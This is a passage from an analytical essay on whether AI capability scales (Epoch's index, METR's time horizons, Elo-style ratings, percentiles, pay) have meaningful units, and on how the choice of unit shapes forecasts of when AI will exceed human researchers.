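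The problem can be serious when a scale covers a wide range of ability, as it does when researchers link tests for different ages to follow children through school. Lewis reports that some linking methods stretch the upper end of the scale and others compress it. Depending on the method, children therefore seem to learn faster or more slowly as they get older, and there is little evidence outside the tests to show which is true. Thurstone's comparisons between ages also depend on his assumption of a normal distribution.

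The ECI also links easy tests to hard ones, but with much less data. A human ability test may have hundreds of questions, each answered by thousands of people, while the ECI has around 50 benchmarks and 200 models by Lewis's count.

### Minutes or logarithms?

METR's time horizon may not avoid these problems, even though minutes are a real unit. A two-hour task takes twice as long as a one-hour task whatever curve anyone assumes, but Lewis shows that a model's horizon is nearly an exponential function of its total score on METR's tasks, doubling with each additional six percentage points.

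That is roughly what we would expect if METR's tasks were spread evenly over the 15 or so doublings between three seconds and 27 hours. If a model's score rose six points every four months, its progress would therefore look steady on a graph of scores and exponential on a graph of minutes.

The same step looks very different on a linear graph and a logarithmic one. METR estimated the horizon at 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. In minutes, the gain of 426 is larger than all earlier progress, from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, it is about 1.3 doublings. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, 13 doublings below Opus 4.5, so the step to Opus 4.6 was about a tenth of the distance from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5.

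Lewis admits this may be "a cheap shot". Opus 4.6 was somewhat above the trend, its horizon is very uncertain, and on the 80% horizon the step was only 40% as large as all earlier progress. But other steps give similar results. Measured in minutes, the gain from Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.5 also exceeded all progress up to Opus 4.1, and the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 30 times the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

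He suggests that the exponential growth comes from how human working time varies with difficulty and ability. Suppose each additional unit of difficulty multiplies the time a person needs by a constant, and a less able person takes a constant multiple of a more able person's time. An AI model that improves by one unit a year would then have an exponentially growing horizon, even though its ability grew linearly. In METR's own experiment, contractors took 14 to 18 times as long as maintainers on the shortest jobs, but hardly anyone would call the maintainers 14 times as capable.

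Lewis also gives the case for measuring capability in minutes. We may perceive ability roughly logarithmically, as we do brightness and loudness, so progress that feels steady might really be exponential. But we would then have to say that a child who goes from times tables to a maths PhD has become many thousands of times better at maths, and that an AI model could be a thousand times better than the average physicist and still be nowhere near discovering general relativity.

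METR's data can't show whether the distances are real, because its formula makes the same predictions with either version of the scale. Minutes are the right unit for measuring how long a task a model can complete. Subject to the margin of error, Opus 4.6 can complete tasks about two and a half times as long as Opus 4.5 can, but that doesn't mean it is two and a half times as capable.

### Epoch AI's case for equal steps

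Epoch AI describes its index as linear, meaning that in theory a ten-point gain should be equally "impressive" whether a model goes from 100 to 110 or from 140 to 150, and a change in the slope of the trend indicates faster or slower progress. It also warns that other things people care about may not scale linearly with the index. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

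On Epoch AI's scale, every doubling of the time horizon adds the same number of points, which is the logarithmic view. By this rule, the step from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would be worth six or seven points. METR's 131-day doubling time would mean a steady gain of about 14 points a year, so a reader could call the same trend linear if the graph shows points, or exponential if it shows the horizon in hours.

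Scores that Epoch AI published for an earlier edition of the index give some idea of what ten points mean in practice. The table shows average scores on two sets of maths problems for models within one point of each level. OTIS Mock AIME consists of practice questions for a school contest, and FrontierMath is much harder.

| ECI | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath, tiers 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 13% | under 1% |
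| 140 | 69% | 7% |
| 150 | 89% | 26% |

In percentage points, the first step is much larger on the school contest and the second is much larger on FrontierMath. The index uses odds to try to solve this problem. If its curve were exactly right, each ten-point step would multiply the odds on a given benchmark by the same factor. On the school contest, the first step multiplies them by about 14 and the second by about four. This is weak evidence against equal steps, because the only model near 150 is GPT-5, in two settings, and a single model can easily depart from the curve. The assumption could be tested with comparisons like this one.

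A different curve probably wouldn't change the overall picture much. Lewis points out that models' ECI scores have a correlation of about 0.97 with their ranks, so even a graph of ranks looks similar. He doesn't take this as support for the scale, because ranks would be a terrible measure of progress. The top rank would rise by one if a company released a single greatly improved model, but by a hundred if it released a hundred small improvements on the way to the same model.

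### METR's case for the long trend

One of the time-horizon paper's main authors offers a different defence in a note for METR. He relies on the long-run trend, because horizons have grown by several orders of magnitude and errors in single values hardly affect it. For example, the slope changes little whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. The results he cares about most are a doubling every six to seven months and the prediction that models will reach a month of work, or 167 hours, in 2030.

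This is a good answer to doubts about measurement error, but Lewis's objection would hold even if every horizon were known exactly, because we still wouldn't know whether capability grows with minutes, with their logarithm or with something else. The objection doesn't affect the claim that horizons have doubled every seven months, which is about human working time. The objection applies only when someone treats that claim as being about how fast AI is becoming more capable.

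### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Both the ECI and the logarithm of METR's horizon have risen faster since about 2024. Lewis thinks both indices may have changed at about the same time, which would make their agreement weaker evidence that progress itself sped up than it appears.

About a quarter of METR's tasks, the shortest ones, come from SWAA, and most of the others come from HCAST. Models' scores started to rise faster at about the point where they had finished the SWAA tasks. An HCAST task may require many small steps in a row, so a slight improvement on each step can greatly increase a model's chance of completing the task. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a chain of 20 steps 36% of the time. At 98% per step, that rises to 67%. A model that improved at a constant rate could therefore gain points slowly on SWAA and quickly on HCAST.

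Something similar may have happened to the ECI. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in maths, coding and reasoning, just as companies began to release models trained to reason at length. The newer benchmarks have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones. The index allows for different slopes, but it has to assume all the curves have the same shape to distinguish a steeper benchmark from a faster-improving model. The new benchmarks may also have made the index give more weight to what the new models did best.

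Epoch AI found the same acceleration when it used only maths benchmarks, though most of those were also new. WeirdML showed no acceleration, which fits Lewis's explanation, but it is a single benchmark, and Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive. A company's decision to train models to reason may well have caused a real acceleration, but the two indices aren't independent enough for their agreement to prove it.

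### Which claims need equal distances?

The order alone is enough to tell which model is ahead, or when a model passed a group of experts, if the people and the models are on the same scale.

A forecast of when models will reach METR's one-month mark of 167 hours depends on the scale. Suppose every future model improves on the last by as much as Opus 4.6 improved on Opus 4.5. Models will need three more steps to reach the mark if we measure the improvement in logarithms, but 22 if we measure it in minutes. Straight lines on a logarithmic graph have predicted well in the past, which is a good reason to prefer the first forecast. But that is evidence about how horizons have grown, not about the true unit of capability.

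Claims about the size of a leap or about progress speeding up usually depend on equal distances on the scale representing equal differences in capability. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, argues that slopes and turning points have no real meaning unless the scores have natural units, and recommends tracking important milestones directly. The date on which a model first completes an important task does not depend on which scale is used.

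We can still compare some distances without a unit. If one company's best model went from below the level of an average expert to above that of a top expert in a year, and another's went only from average to top expert, the first company made more progress on any scale, because its gain includes all of the other's. We can also compare speeds over the same range. If the leading models took two years to go from skilled generalist to domain expert, and a later group took one, the later group was faster whatever the distance between those levels. We can't compare this year's progress at the frontier with last year's in this way, because the best models cover a different range each year.

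## In what unit could differences among experts be expressed?

Three experts do the same job equally well, in 8, 4 and 1 hours. In hours, the gap between the slowest and the middle expert is 4, and the gap between the middle and the fastest is 3. In halvings of the time, the gaps are 1 and 2, because the middle expert is twice as fast as the slowest and the fastest is four times as fast as the middle one. In jobs per eight-hour day, the experts manage 1, 2 and 8, so the gaps are 1 and 6.

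How much better one expert is than another depends on the unit, even when the completion times are the same, and each unit suits a different purpose. A client with one urgent job cares about hours saved, while an employer with an endless supply of such jobs cares about jobs per day. Halvings of completion time are best for predicting how the experts would compare on longer jobs, if their speeds differ by a constant factor.

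### Winning odds

In games, the usual unit is the chance of winning. The Bradley-Terry model gives every player a positive strength, s, and assumes that

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

A's odds of winning are therefore s_A to s_B. The Elo rating, R, which chess players use, can be written as 400 times the base-10 logarithm of strength, plus a constant. Substituting this into the odds gives

odds that A beats B = 10^((R_A − R_B)/400)

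On the Elo scale, a lead of 200 points means odds of about 3 to 1, 400 points means 10 to 1 (a 91% chance of winning), and 800 points means 100 to 1. The formula behind these odds is the curve used in item response theory (IRT), with an opponent in place of an item.

If the model holds, an extra 100 points multiplies a player's odds against any opponent by about 1.8, so a gap in points means the same thing anywhere on the rating scale. Strength has a true zero, unlike the rating, whose zero is arbitrary, and doubling a player's strength doubles their odds against everyone.

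The size of a lead also depends on how much luck the contest involves. Suppose the experts who typically need 8 and 4 hours race each other on many jobs, and each expert's times vary from job to job as much as METR's baselines vary between people. The four-hour expert wins about 72% of the races, a lead of 160 points. If the times vary half as much on a logarithmic scale, but the typical times stay the same, that expert wins 87% and leads by about 340 points.

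Very large leads are impossible to measure. If a chess program plays someone 1,000 times and wins every game, we can infer that it leads by roughly 1,000 points or more, but the lead could just as well be 2,000.

### When rating differences do not add up

Adding differences in Elo ratings multiplies the odds. If A has 3 to 1 odds of beating B, and B has the same odds of beating C, A should have 9 to 1 odds of beating C. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) shows that this rule can fail so badly that the ratings put players in the wrong order.

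Suppose A beats both B and C 55% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. The order of skill is clearly A, B, C. But if all three play each other equally often, B wins more games in total than A, and the best-fitting Elo ratings put B about 77 points ahead of A. These ratings imply that B will win 61% of the games against A, when B really wins 45%. B's rating is high because B beats C so often, and without C's games A would be rated above B.

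No rating can represent a cycle, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. If each wins 70% of the time against the player they usually beat, Elo gives all three the same rating and predicts a 50% chance of winning for each player in every game.

Experts can form a cycle without competing directly. Suppose the order of three scientists, from best to worst, is A, B, C in maths, B, C, A in physics, and C, A, B in chemistry. A then beats B in two of the three subjects, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two. Someone who rates them by how often one outperforms another will find them equal, although they differ in every subject.

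Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player two numbers, a strength and a consistency. A very consistent player reliably beats weaker opponents and reliably loses to stronger ones. In the example with the 55% and 95% win rates, A would have the greatest strength but a low consistency, and the model would predict all three results exactly. But its predictions would be the same whether A's lead over B in strength were equal to B's lead over C or only a third as large. The second number improves the predictions, but the win rates no longer determine how far apart the players are in strength.

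The methods were tested on invented games by hiding 20% of the win rates and predicting them from the rest. Elo's typical error was 28 percentage points when a game was purely cyclic, and 10 points when it was three quarters ordinary Elo and one quarter cyclic. In the mixed game, using two numbers per player hardly reduced the error, but using four reduced it to below 3 points.

Real games seem closer to a simple order. Bertrand and colleagues analysed 4.7 million online chess games and 1.7 million games of StarCraft II, a strategy game that its players believe contains cycles. Among pairs of chess players who had played each other more than 80 times, they found an order without cycles. StarCraft II looked less orderly than chess, even when they used only pairs who had played each other more than 200 times.

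This is better evidence for ranking strong players than for treating equal rating gaps as equal differences in skill. All the chess players had high ratings, and people who have played each other 80 times are probably close in strength. The data therefore can't show whether rating differences add up all the way from a beginner to a grandmaster.

### Ratings for AI systems

Codeforces, a website for programming contests, calculates similar ratings from contest results. Finishing above another contestant counts as beating them, so researchers can rate an AI model by working out where it would have finished. A model rated 400 points above a person would finish above them about ten times out of eleven. This puts people and AI on one scale, and its scores have a clear meaning, unlike those on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

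A gap in ratings only measures how often one contestant finishes above another in a particular kind of contest. Suppose a model finishes above a programmer in 999 contests out of 1,000, which corresponds to a lead of about 1,200 rating points. It might do so by solving one more problem each time. The lead would not show that the model is a thousand times better at programming, or that it would be equally far ahead in maintaining a large program for a year.

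The Elo formula also works when judges compare two pieces of work. In OpenAI's GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with professionals, which puts it 17 Elo points below them if each tie counts as a win. This figure depends on what the judges noticed and how much they cared about it.

### Speed ratios and work that never gets finished

A speed ratio needs no opponent and has a true zero. It is a good unit for work that everyone can finish to the same standard, such as the job that takes our three experts 8, 4 and 1 hours.

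A ratio of completion times can't measure the difference between two experts on a job that one of them can't finish. Suppose one expert takes eight times as long as another on ten ordinary jobs, but would never solve an eleventh, which requires an idea the slower expert doesn't have. The average ratio over the ten finished jobs is eight, but this leaves out the job on which the two differ most. Including that job would make the average infinite.

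Adding more people doesn't always make up for lower skill. The economist Sherwin Rosen argued in 1981 that a succession of mediocre singers does not add up to one outstanding performance. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* makes the same point about sprinters, since several slow runners can't replace one fast one. Eight experts who each need eight hours for a job can match the daily output of one who needs an hour, if there are enough separate jobs. But if a client needs a single indivisible job done in two hours, adding more of the slower experts won't help.

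Adding weaker people does improve a group's chance of success when each has some chance of succeeding and a good answer is easy to recognise. If each of 22 people independently has a 10% chance of solving a problem, there is a 90% chance that at least one will. But people's chances are rarely independent. The eight teams in the FrontierMath contest together solved fewer than twice as many problems as the average team.

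Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, try to express the speed, number and quality of researchers in one unit, the pace of a company's research. They use it to forecast how quickly AI would improve once it could do AI research. They estimate that making every researcher work 30 times as fast would speed up progress only sevenfold, because the computing power for experiments would stay the same. Also having 30 times as many researchers would multiply the pace by about 3 again, and making everyone as good as the best researcher would multiply it by another 2.5.

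On these figures, raising everyone to the level of the best would help nearly as much as having 30 times the staff. The figures are guesses, based partly on informal polls, and the 90% interval for the effect of the extra staff runs from 1.5 to 6. They still show why "worth 30 researchers" and "30 times as fast" are different claims.

### Rarity is not size

We can also describe experts by how few people match them. In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AI performance based on percentiles of skilled adults. A system is "competent" if it reaches the 50th percentile, "expert" at the 90th, "virtuoso" at the 99th, and "superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. Test designers can grade tasks similarly, for example by adding a level each time the share of people who succeed falls by a factor of ten.

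Measuring skill by its rarity lets us compare experts in fields that have no common task. We need only a ranking of the people in each profession to say that a violinist and a surgeon are both at the 99th percentile of their professions.

A ranking doesn't show how much better one expert is than another, and a person's rank depends on who else is in the group. If 1,000 people who have never trained join a race with 1,000 runners, the winner goes from best of 1,000 to best of 2,000 without running any faster.

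Designers of IQ tests convert percentiles into standard deviations on a bell curve, so the 90th percentile becomes 1.3 standard deviations above the median, the 99th becomes 2.3 and the 99.9th becomes 3.1. This only relabels the percentiles and doesn't recover the size of the differences in skill.

The same percentile can correspond to very different amounts of skill, depending on how much the group varies. If a group varies as much as METR estimates its baseliners do, someone at the 99th percentile for speed is about seven times as fast as the median person. In a group that varies half as much on a logarithmic scale, someone at that percentile is only 2.7 times as fast as the median.

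Rarity also can't distinguish between levels of skill above that of the best living person. With about eight billion people alive, the best person at something is one in eight billion, or about 6.3 standard deviations above the median. An AI system slightly better than this person and one enormously better would both rank above 100% of people.

### Pay and output

Money is a shared unit for very different kinds of work. Epoch AI gives the ratio of pay at the 90th percentile to median pay in five American occupations. The ratio was highest for actors, at 4.2, and lowest for truck drivers, at 1.4.

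This doesn't show that actors differ three times as much in skill as truck drivers do. Epoch AI explains that a tiny advantage in quality can be worth a great deal when quantity can't replace it. Millions of people can watch the same film, so a studio may pay far more for a slightly more popular actor, while a slightly better driver can still drive only one truck.

Economic output is the most useful unit for questions about economic output. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported testing six AI models on real work of its own. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index. So even the highest score on a scale of test performance doesn't guarantee work that an employer would accept.

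### Converting test scores into hours

If the units had stable exchange rates, it would matter less which one we chose. Ho and colleagues looked for an exchange rate between their capability scale, on which the Epoch Capabilities Index is based, and METR's time horizon. They fitted a line to about 60% of the AI models that had both measurements and checked it on the rest. The result was

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

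The R² was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. The formula gives 181 minutes for GPT-5, against METR's 137, and 15 minutes for the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against METR's 29. Both results are within a factor of two of METR's, so the formula is reasonably accurate for models of that period.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab put groups of people on almost the same scale, so we can convert their scores too:

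| Group | Capability | Time horizon from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | 5 seconds |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | 3 minutes |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 2 hours |
| Top performer | 4.53 | 3,100 hours |

The gap of 1.99 between domain experts and top performers becomes a factor of exp(3.69 × 1.99), or about 1,500, in task length. A domain expert would have an even chance of completing a two-hour task, and a top performer would have an even chance of completing one that takes a year and a half of full-time work.

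Small changes to the scale change the factor considerably. GPT-5 scores 2.65 in the paper by Ho and colleagues and 2.81 in the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's version. If the lab's whole scale is stretched in that proportion, correcting for it lowers the factor from 1,500 to about 1,000. The top performers' score is also based on very few people and is far above the score of any model used to derive the formula.

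However, better data wouldn't be enough, because the formula is wrong lower on the scale. It gives three minutes for skilled generalists, but they include computer science students, who can certainly complete longer software tasks. The formula fails for them because it describes how two abilities have grown together in AI models, whereas a student who gets most doctoral science questions wrong can still work on a program for a week. The factor of 1,500 therefore doesn't measure how far top performers are ahead of other experts.

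### Defining superintelligence by a multiple of the human gap

Some forecasts nevertheless depend on a unit for differences between experts. Kokotajlo and Lifland define a "superhuman AI researcher" as one that can do the job of the best human researcher, but faster and in many copies. Their next milestone, a "superintelligent AI researcher", is better than the best human by twice the gap between the best and the median researcher at an AI company.

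One proposal measures differences in skill in doublings of the value of a researcher's labour, but its explanation contains two versions of the rule. In one, the AI's lead over the best researcher is "2 doublings more" than the best researcher's lead over the median. In the other, the AI's lead is twice as large as the best researcher's on a logarithmic scale.

For the size of the human gap, they asked friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person instead of the median one. The median of the eight answers was 6.25 times faster. If we treat this as the value of the best researcher relative to the median, "twice the gap" can mean very different things:

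| How we measure the gap | Value of the AI's labour compared with the best researcher's |
|---|---|
| Difference in value | 2.7 times |
| Two more doublings | 25 times |
| Twice as many doublings | 39 times |

The two versions that use doublings agree only if the best researcher is worth exactly four median ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed a factor of four before they saw the survey answers, which may be why they treated the versions as the same.

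Another problem is that the survey asks about the progress of a whole company, which depends on computing power as well as people, while the definition is about skill and explicitly excludes limits on computing power. If those limits hold back a company of brilliant researchers, the difference in skill must be larger than 6.25 to produce the same speed-up. In any case, eight friends' answers to a hypothetical question are weak evidence for either the company's speed-up or the difference in skill.

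The choice of unit affects the forecast. In one of their examples, ten years of human research lead to an AI as good as the median researcher, and five more lead to one as good as the best, so accumulated research grows by a factor of 1.5. They assume that multiplying research by a given factor always multiplies labour value by the same factor. Surpassing the best researcher by twice the gap between the median and the best would then require multiplying the 15 years by 1.5 twice, which gives about 34 years, or 19 more. If equal amounts of research closed equal gaps instead, it would take only ten more years.

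They also assume that the value of researchers' labour follows a lognormal distribution, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. They admit this may be wrong, partly because companies reject most of the people who would be in the lower half.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, a December 2025 update, keeps the multiple of two but measures the gap in standard deviations. It uses a bell curve to convert the percentile an AI would occupy among the company's researchers into standard deviations. An AI is a superintelligent AI researcher if it is twice as far above the best human researcher as that researcher is above the median. The definition of artificial superintelligence is similar, but compares the AI with the best humans and the median professional at virtually all cognitive tasks.

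This removes the ambiguity about doublings, but the new unit measures rarity. If the company has 1,000 researchers, the best is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so a superintelligent AI researcher must be 9.3 above it. Only about one person in 100 billion billion would be that good. No such person has ever lived, so the AI Futures Project imagines drawing an endless supply of researchers from the process that produced the real ones, for instance by sampling parallel Earths.

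At a company with 100 researchers, the best is only 2.3 standard deviations above the median. The AI would then need to be as good as one person in about 700 billion. The smaller company sets a far lower bar, even if its typical researchers are just as good. The AI Futures Project deals with this for artificial superintelligence by imagining that everyone who took the SAT, an American college admission test, had trained for the profession. That fixes the population, but nobody can observe how it would perform.

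The definition also doesn't say how much better at research someone that rare would be. Forecasting the effect on progress therefore takes a further assumption about how ability rises with each standard deviation beyond the human range. For this, the AI Futures Project uses an estimate of how much more valuable the best researchers' choice of experiments is than the median researcher's, along with data on how fast AI has moved through the human range on various measures. It acknowledges that many of the model's inputs are intuitive guesses. Even good data from within the human range wouldn't settle what happens at nine standard deviations.

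If researchers can establish only an order, several of the project's milestones are still usable. An "automated coder" can replace a company's entire coding staff. A superhuman AI researcher, as redefined in the update, is as good as the best human at choosing and interpreting experiments. Another milestone requires an AI to be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. These definitions require the AI to reach a level of performance, but not to exceed it by any particular distance. The two definitions of superintelligence, by contrast, would be reduced to "better than the best human", because researchers could not tell when a system is far enough ahead.

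Forecasters could specify how far an AI must surpass human experts by choosing a handicap that someone could test. For example, they might require an AI researcher to produce better results than the best human team even when the team has ten times the computing power. Computing power is only one possible unit for the lead, and the result could change with the research problem. But two people who disagree about what a standard deviation of research ability means could still agree on whether an AI had passed the test.
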